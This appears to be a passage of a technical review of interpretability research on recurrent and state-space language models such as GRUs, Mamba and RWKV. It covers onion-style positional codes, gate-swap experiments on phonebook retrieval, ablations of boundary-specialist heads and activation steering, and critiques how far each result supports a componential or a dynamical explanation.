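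In a toy version, the scale is multiplied by a factor of 0.4 at each position, and the network reads B, A, A. Its state is then B + 0.4A + 0.16A, or B + 0.56A. The network outputs B because it is the largest part. It then reads its own output and subtracts B, which leaves 0.56A. It outputs A, subtracts 0.4A, and outputs A again from the remaining 0.16A. This works because the scales of the later tokens always add up to less than the current token's scale, as long as the factor is below one half.

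A dictionary of directions applied to the state B + 0.56A could show that A and B are present. Recovering their order, and the fact that A occurs twice, requires the exact coefficients and the procedure for removing one token at a time. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next.

They tested the idea by editing the state at the end of the input and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. The first kind of edit swapped a separate set of directions for each position, the second did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the third added one token and subtracted another at the scale for that position. The table gives the percentage of edited sequences that the network repeated correctly.

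| Units in the GRU | Task accuracy | Directions for positions | Directions for pairs | Edit by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The two smallest networks did the task well, but edits based on directions almost never worked on them. In networks with 64 units, a linear probe recovered 1% of whole sequences, while a probe that removed one token at a time recovered 97%. The larger networks used separate directions, but edits by scale worked on them too, so the success of such an edit doesn't by itself prove that a network uses the onion code.

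The researchers found the code, which the search for directions had missed, by looking at how the gates changed over time. In the small networks, the gates closed gradually and together over the sequence, so each token entered the state more weakly than the one before. In the largest, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which gave each position its own part of the state.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists this result as a counterexample to the claim that networks represent all features as directions. The result does not contradict the weaker claim that they represent some features this way. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) reports a variation on the onion code in a recurrent network that repeats words. Each speech sound's contribution shrank with its position, as in the onion code, but its direction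 also changed. The paper proposes that size and rotation encode position together.

### Whether Mamba or RWKV could use such a code

Csordás and colleagues suspect that state space models can learn onion representations but did not test any. The linear update of Mamba and RWKV does not rule out these representations. The toy model in their paper adds each token to the state at a given scale, which is a linear update once the scale is known. Only picking the largest token has to be nonlinear, and a language model does that when it chooses its output.

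Mamba's selection gate could produce the scales by itself. If a state entry has A = −1 and B = 1, and the gate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.08 over three tokens, the three writes end up with weights of about 0.38, 0.18 and 0.08, so the first outweighs the other two combined. A layer computes its gate from its input, so lower layers would have to supply a position signal. When the model reads its own output, the layer could remove a token with a write of the opposite sign.

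Ordinary decay creates a similar code in reverse. With a constant gate, the newest write is the largest and older ones shrink. The delta rule can do the same to values written under a single key. With a replacement rate of 0.6 and no other decay, the newest value has a weight of 0.6, the one before it 0.24 and the one before that about 0.1. An SAE might represent an old and a new copy of the same write with one dictionary item at different strengths, and a rule that keeps only the 32 strongest items could drop the old copy.

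The size of the state is a better reason to expect less of this in language models. Only GRUs with 48 or 64 units used the onion code alone, and they had too little room for a separate direction for each token at each position. One head in Qwen3.5-0.8B has 16,384 state entries. The matrix states of Gated DeltaNet and of RWKV from version 5 onwards also let a model store values under different keys, so it has less need to separate them by magnitude. But a language model has to remember far more than nine tokens from a set of 30, so it may still have to share directions. A researcher could look for the code in a trained Mamba or RWKV by editing one token's contribution at different scales and checking whether the scale determines which position changes in the output.

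## Experiments that intervene on gates and state

The selection gate controls both writing and forgetting, so it is a good place to test whether componential tools can deal with memory over time. Three 2026 studies either apply patching, probes or ablation (switching parts off) to the gates, or use the gates to choose which parts to change.

### A phonebook with the question first

Researchers usually attribute Mamba's poor retrieval to its fixed-size state, which has to store a whole text before the question appears. Yarden and colleagues removed this difficulty by putting the question first. They name a person in the prompt, tell the model to memorise that person's phone number, list a phonebook with lines such as "John Doe: 3948874628", and then ask for the number. In principle, the state needs to hold only one line of the phonebook. Ten random digits amount to about 33 bits, while the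 state of a single layer has over a million entries.

The experiments covered two Mamba-2 models, NVIDIA's general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters and Mistral's coding model, Codestral-Mamba, with 7.3 billion. Most used 150 phonebook entries for the NVIDIA model and 400 for Codestral-Mamba. Each entry takes roughly 14 tokens or more, so the texts have over 2,000 and 5,000 tokens respectively, far more than the prompts in the circuit studies.

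Accuracy fell gradually as the phonebook grew. In a second version of the task, the word "target" appeared before the correct entry. This more than doubled the 8B model's accuracy on long phonebooks, and accuracy still declined with length, but much less steeply.

To find where the two versions diverge, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained probes on the recurrent state at entries after the target. The probes recovered the target's profession more accurately, and in much earlier layers, when the entry had a flag. The failure therefore seems to lie in how the model stores the information, not in how it reads out the answer. The gates also separated the target's digits from other digits earlier and more clearly in the flagged version.

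### Swapping the gates of ten tokens

The main experiment tests whether this difference in the gates causes the difference in accuracy.

1. Run the flagged and unflagged prompts, and record the selection gates at the target's ten digits in every layer.
2. Run the unflagged prompt again with the gates from the flagged run at those ten tokens.
3. Do the reverse, putting the unflagged gates into the flagged prompt.

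The first swap raised accuracy on the unflagged task almost to the flagged level, and the second lowered flagged accuracy to the unflagged level. Intervening on ten tokens replaces 71,680 gate values in the 8B model, which has 56 layers with 128 heads each. This is a large intervention, but it is still specific because it leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged.

Yarden and colleagues also multiplied the unflagged gates at the same tokens by a constant. Large factors brought accuracy close to perfect, and factors below 1 could bring it close to zero. This shows that the gates have enough control over the state to make retrieval succeed or fail, though it isn't a practical repair because the researchers have to supply the answer's location.

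These results are hard to explain by simple memory decay, in which the model stores the number well and then loses it while reading hundreds of other lines. The swap doesn't directly change the gates at those later lines, although it can change them indirectly through the layers above. Much of the failure must therefore happen when the model stores the number.

Write strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because every later gate weakens what is left of a digit. Raising all ten digits' gates therefore makes each digit erase more of the ones before it. The table uses invented values to track the first digit of a number (B and x are 1, and 1,000 tokens with a gate of 0.01 follow the number).

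| Decay constant A | Gate at the ten digits | First digit's contribution after the tenth digit | After 1,000 more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| −0.01 | 0.5 | 0.478 | 0.433 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.041 | practically nothing |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.006 | practically nothing |

In the slow entry, the larger gate leaves almost five times as much of the digit at the end as the smaller one does. In the fast entry, the larger gate leaves less of the digit even right after the number, and nothing useful remains at the end with either gate. Scaling the gates presumably works because some heads fade slowly enough to keep a strong write, although later tokens may renew the number instead.

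Interference is another possibility. A state that keeps everything also keeps the 149 wrong numbers, and a stronger write helps the right one stand out even if nothing fades. A larger gate also erases more of the earlier lines. The swap can't separate these effects, because Δ sets both the write and the decay. LongMamba, which skips unimportant tokens, has the same ambiguity. A researcher could resolve it by using the flagged gates only in the write and the unflagged ones in the decay factor, then doing the reverse.

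### Relevance that arrives too late

Even when the model has already read the question, its gates don't respond to the right entry, perhaps because information about relevance reaches them only gradually across layers. Yarden and colleagues trained probes to tell the target's last digit from the last digits of other entries. With the flag, a probe on the token's representation could do this after one or two layers. Even this requires some memory in the recurrent state, since the flag is at least 13 tokens back and two layers of convolution reach only six. Without the flag, the probe's performance levelled off only after nearly ten layers. Probes on the gates took longer in both versions, improving gradually over roughly ten layers from about the point where relevance first became readable in the token's representation.

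They then repeated the gate swap on the first layer, then the first two, and so on. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the early and middle layers, in many small steps. In the earlier of these layers, the representation already showed perfectly that the entry was relevant, but the gates did not yet reflect it. Replacing the whole representation at the ten digits, which also corrects B and C, produced a pattern very similar to that from replacing the gates alone. So the gates seem to be the main fault in these layers.

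The probes show only roughly when the signal appears. In the 8B model, a gate probe takes 128 numbers as input and a representation probe takes 4,096. A probe might also detect differences between gates that are too small to affect what the model stores. The layer-by-layer swap doesn't have this problem, because it measures accuracy directly.

The delay probably occurs partly because a layer never computes its gate from its own state. If layer 3's state holds the name in the question and the same name appears in the phonebook, layer 3 can't compare the two and open its gate. It has to read the stored name out into the residual stream, where only the gates of later layers can respond to it. An LSTM's gates depend on its previous state, so they could make the comparison within one layer. Yarden and colleagues mention gates that don't depend on the layer's state as a possible cause, along with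 training that rewards attention to nearby text, but tested neither.

A supporter of componential explanation can reasonably cite this study as evidence. Yarden and colleagues found the fault with patching and probes, and they explain it as a signal that arrives too late in a sequence of layers, without mentioning attractors or trajectories. But the quantity they patched is the step size of the recurrence. Their account also doesn't explain why accuracy keeps falling with length even when the flag is present. Explaining that requires the fading of the write, interference from other entries, or both. The task is also artificial, and they could not repeat the experiment on Mamba-3 because the available models are too small to do the task reliably.

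### Heads that respond to boundaries

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) asked whether the heads with a distinctive gate pattern are the ones that produce the model's behavior. They studied the "state sink", their term for the tendency of Mamba's gates to open unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that starts a text. The name comes from the attention sink, the large share of attention that many transformers give to the first token. A large gate at a line break clears much of the old state. At the start of a text there is no old state to clear, so a large gate only writes the marker strongly.

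The researchers ran the models on 30 Wikipedia documents and compared each head's average gate signal at four kinds of token with its signal elsewhere. They labelled a head a start specialist if its signal passed a threshold only for the start marker. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, 254 of the 5,120 heads qualified. Another 1,810 were "dual" heads, which passed the threshold for exactly two kinds of token.

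For comparison, Jiang and Zhang selected a set of the same number of heads with the highest gate activity. This set shared only 13 heads with the specialists, about as many as two random sets of this size would share. A head can be very active at the start marker without counting as a specialist, because it is also active at line breaks.

They then zeroed the output of each set of heads and compared the rise in the model's loss with the rise from zeroing random heads. The table gives the results in nats, where a rise of 1 nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7. In the smaller model, each set contains 251 heads, and the two sets share 11.

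| Model and tokens tested | Specialists | Most active heads | Shared heads only | Specialists without shared heads | Most active without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first eight tokens | 0.81 | 3.22 | 1.02 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | 1.21 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, first eight tokens | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.26 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 3.40 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

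The most active heads matter at least as much as the specialists in every row, so a researcher who used only the specialist label would have missed important heads. The last three columns show what happens without the heads that the two sets share. In the smaller model, the specialists do less damage than random heads once the 11 shared heads are left out. In the larger model, the most active heads have no clear effect on the first eight tokens without the 13 shared ones. Both remaining sets have a clear effect only for line breaks in the larger model, but one of them does in every other row, so the shared heads don't account for all of the effect.

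Jiang and Zhang registered the main experiments in advance but added this comparison later, during revision.

### Changing the gates or removing the heads

The researchers also changed the gates in the same specialist heads while leaving the output connected. One intervention removed the gate's token-dependent part, leaving only a learned constant. Another set the gate signal to a median value. Neither changed the loss by more than 0.16 nats, whereas suppressing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

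The experiment shows that varying these heads' gates from token to token makes little difference to the predictions tested. The heads' dynamics may still matter, because a head with a constant gate still writes to its state, which fades at a fixed rate, as in state space models before Mamba. Half of the results concern the first eight tokens of a text, when little has had time to fade. Removing a head's output should have a larger effect than holding its gate constant, because it removes everything the head does.

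This does not contradict the phonebook result either, where changing only the gates determined whether the model succeeded. Yarden and colleagues changed the gates of all heads rather than 5% of them, did so at exactly the tokens that held the answer, and tested recall from a text of over 2,000 tokens. But the comparison suggests that the heads with the most striking gate activity at boundaries need not be the ones whose gating matters most.

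Jiang and Zhang also tested whether the models could recall a fact hidden in about 1,000 tokens of other text. The 2.7B model succeeded in all 30 trials with every head intact and in none without the specialists. A trial counted as a success if the average loss on the answer was below 3 nats, which corresponds to a probability above about 5% per token. This threshold is generous, but the loss was far from it in both conditions, rising from 0.03 to 9.70 when the specialists were removed.

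Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads, or other heads with strong gate activity, left all 30 successes intact, while removing the dual heads cut success to 40%. The specialist label is therefore more informative on this task than it was for the loss. The control set contained no specialists, so it left out the 13 shared heads. Removing only those 13 would show whether retrieval depends on a much smaller group than the label suggests.

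### Channels with their own gates

In the original Mamba, every channel has its own gate, and the specialist label better predicts which channels matter for early tokens. Removing the specialist channels raised the loss on the first eight tokens more than removing random channels did, by 3.76 nats in the 130M model and 2.13 nats in the 2.8B model. Setting the gates to zero also had a large effect, raising the loss by 3.02 nats in the smaller model and 1.71 nats in the larger one, close to the 3.97 and 1.87 nats from removing the output.

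But Jiang and Zhang point out that this intervention differs from the one in Mamba-2. In the original Mamba, it sets the whole gate to zero, including the learned constant. The decay factor is then 1 and the write is 0, so the state stays empty and the recurrence contributes nothing. An effect similar to removing the output is therefore unsurprising. Setting the gates to a median value, which leaves the channels working, raised the loss by only 0.30 and 0.39 nats. Those increases are still larger than the 0.09 and 0.03 nats in the two Mamba-2 models, but the difference is much smaller than with zeroing.

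The label "specialist" may not identify a unique set of channels in the original Mamba either, although the comparison of overlapping sets covers only Mamba-2. On the retrieval task, the original Mamba also fell from 30 successes to none when the researchers removed its specialists, but it failed just as badly when they removed other channels with strong gate activity.

Jiang and Zhang suspect that the shared gate explains the difference. If 64 channels share one gate, that gate may need to handle several kinds of boundary. To test whether larger units alone could produce the pattern, they randomly grouped the 2.8B Mamba's channels, up to 64 at a time. The share of start specialists stayed at about 29%, compared with 5% of heads in Mamba-2. Larger units alone therefore don't explain the difference, but the two models also differ in state size and training data.

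### What non-unique circuits imply

One could take these results to favour a distributed, dynamical account, because if no particular set of heads is the circuit, the state as a whole may produce the behaviour.

However, removing heads shows whether the model needs them, and a single process can need two separate sets. If one set tracks the topic and another tracks the sentence structure, a prediction may depend on both, and removing either will harm it. Each probe would then have found part of one larger circuit. To show that the two sets are alternative circuits, a researcher would have to show that each is sufficient without the other. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran a test of this kind when they searched for minimal sets of layers, and every set they found included the same two layers. Jiang and Zhang only removed heads, so their results don't distinguish one large circuit from several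 alternative ones.

The specialists and the dual heads interact. In the 2.7B model, removing the specialists raised the loss at line breaks by 7.50 nats, and removing the dual heads lowered it by 0.87. If the two effects were independent, removing both would raise the loss by 6.63 nats, but it rose by 9.36. The effect of the dual heads therefore depends on whether the specialists are present. This counts against the premise that the parts of these models have neatly separable jobs, but it is not yet a reason to prefer dynamical explanations, because parts can also interact in a network with no memory.

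A mechanism can be distributed without being dynamical. The line attractor in the sentiment classifiers was spread over many units, but the explanation was dynamical because of the attractor's time constants. Jiang and Zhang did not measure how long anything lasts in the state. Support for a dynamical reading would be stronger if a direction across the states of many heads faded slowly and predicted the loss better than any similarly sized set of heads.

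On balance, the evidence supports choosing better parts rather than changing the kind of explanation. Heads may be too coarse a unit when 64 channels share a gate, and the few shared heads have effects out of proportion to their number. The results still weaken the case for circuits that rest on one probe. Even the measurement of the state sink is unstable, since four other measures, one of them based on LongMamba, agreed with the specialist labels only slightly better than chance. As an easy check, Jiang and Zhang recommend finding a second set of parts with a different kind of probe and removing the parts that only one of the two probes found.

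### Steering with activations that vary

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, by Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), tries to use the gate to improve the model. The method has four steps, shown here for Mamba-130M:

1. Look for an unusual layer. A technique that splits the model's weights into sparsely used components showed a spike in entropy (a measure of how widely influence is spread over them) at layer 20 of 24.
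2. Use hidden attention weights to average that layer's activations over the tokens of a text, which gives a vector with 768 entries. Each entry counts as a "subspace".
3. Keep the entries that vary most across a large collection of texts. There are 668 of these, and the paper calls them delta-sensitive, after Δ.
4. Set each one to zero and measure the loss of accuracy. Multiply the 435 that matter most by 5 and another 155 with little effect by 2.

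The intervention requires no retraining. Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% over six benchmarks and seven models, though the abstract in the conference listing gives the number of models as five. Leaving out the cases with no improvement raises the average to 23%. In Mamba-130M, the success rate for finding a fact in a 1,000-token text rose from 84% to 92%.

The link to the gate is weaker than the method's name implies. The selection procedure measures how much activations vary, which can happen for many reasons other than the gate. Nobody changed Δ to see which entries responded. The procedure also keeps 87% of the entries, which is hard to call a bottleneck. It is unclear whether the method steers the recurrent state, because its vector has 768 entries, the width of this model's residual stream, while the layer has 1,536 channels with several state entries each.

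The analysis of the weights provides better evidence about the gate, tracing the spike at layer 20 largely to the learned constant in the formula for Δ. Mohan and colleagues' conference slides report similar spikes in five Mamba models, at 83% to 90% of their depth. The paper also claims that this constant fixes the model's timescale for all inputs, but that doesn't follow, because Mamba adds a token-dependent term to the constant before computing the gate.

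Some of the results also conflict. The paper reports a 17.5% gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but a table of controls gives the same IFEval accuracy, 72.5%, with and without steering. In another test, setting the delta-sensitive entries to zero raised next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%. If strengthening these entries and deleting them both help, the gain from strengthening them doesn't show that they carry information the model needs.

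Mohan and colleagues also trained a new architecture, Stable-Mamba, which runs three recurrences in parallel. Their decay factors start at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, which correspond to time constants of about 3, 9 and 50 tokens. This design tests the dynamical idea that the model needs several timescales, and Stable-Mamba did better on most of the benchmarks. But it also has sparse attention, extra gates and other changes, and the researchers acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test each one separately. They also say that their method may not carry over to other architectures or much larger models, that other metrics might work better, and that they don't know whether it helps with tasks such as large-scale reasoning.

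### Trajectories, stability and RWKV

None of these three studies follows the state from token to token or tests whether small disturbances to it die out. Yarden and colleagues came closest by recording the state at up to 64 points after the target entry, but they report the results by layer. Sorting the results by distance from the target would show how quickly the information becomes harder to read. One could predict this decline from the gates, because their sum after the target determines what share of the write survives in each head. If fading explains the remaining failures, the model should fail mostly on phonebooks where this share is small in the heads that store the number.

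*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) does treat a pretrained Mamba as a dynamical system, but its time variable runs through depth. It represents each token as a point on a sphere and lets all the points move together:

dxₗ/dt = P(Σⱼ Aₗⱼ xⱼ),

where xₗ is the vector for token l, the sum covers that token and all earlier ones, and P keeps the point on the sphere. The influence of an earlier token includes the familiar factor exp(−a ΣΔ), with the sum running over the gates since that token. The recurrence over tokens therefore appears only as a set of weights. An attractor of this system would describe how token vectors change from layer to layer, not how long a layer remembers a name.

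All three intervention studies also leave out RWKV. The direct evidence about its state still comes mainly from state steering and the WriteSAE replacement test. The phonebook experiment would be especially informative on RWKV-6, which computes its decay factors separately from its keys and values. Patching the decay factors would change how much of the old state survives, and patching the keys or values would change what the layer writes. Mamba's gate combines these two effects, but they would be easy to test separately in RWKV-6.
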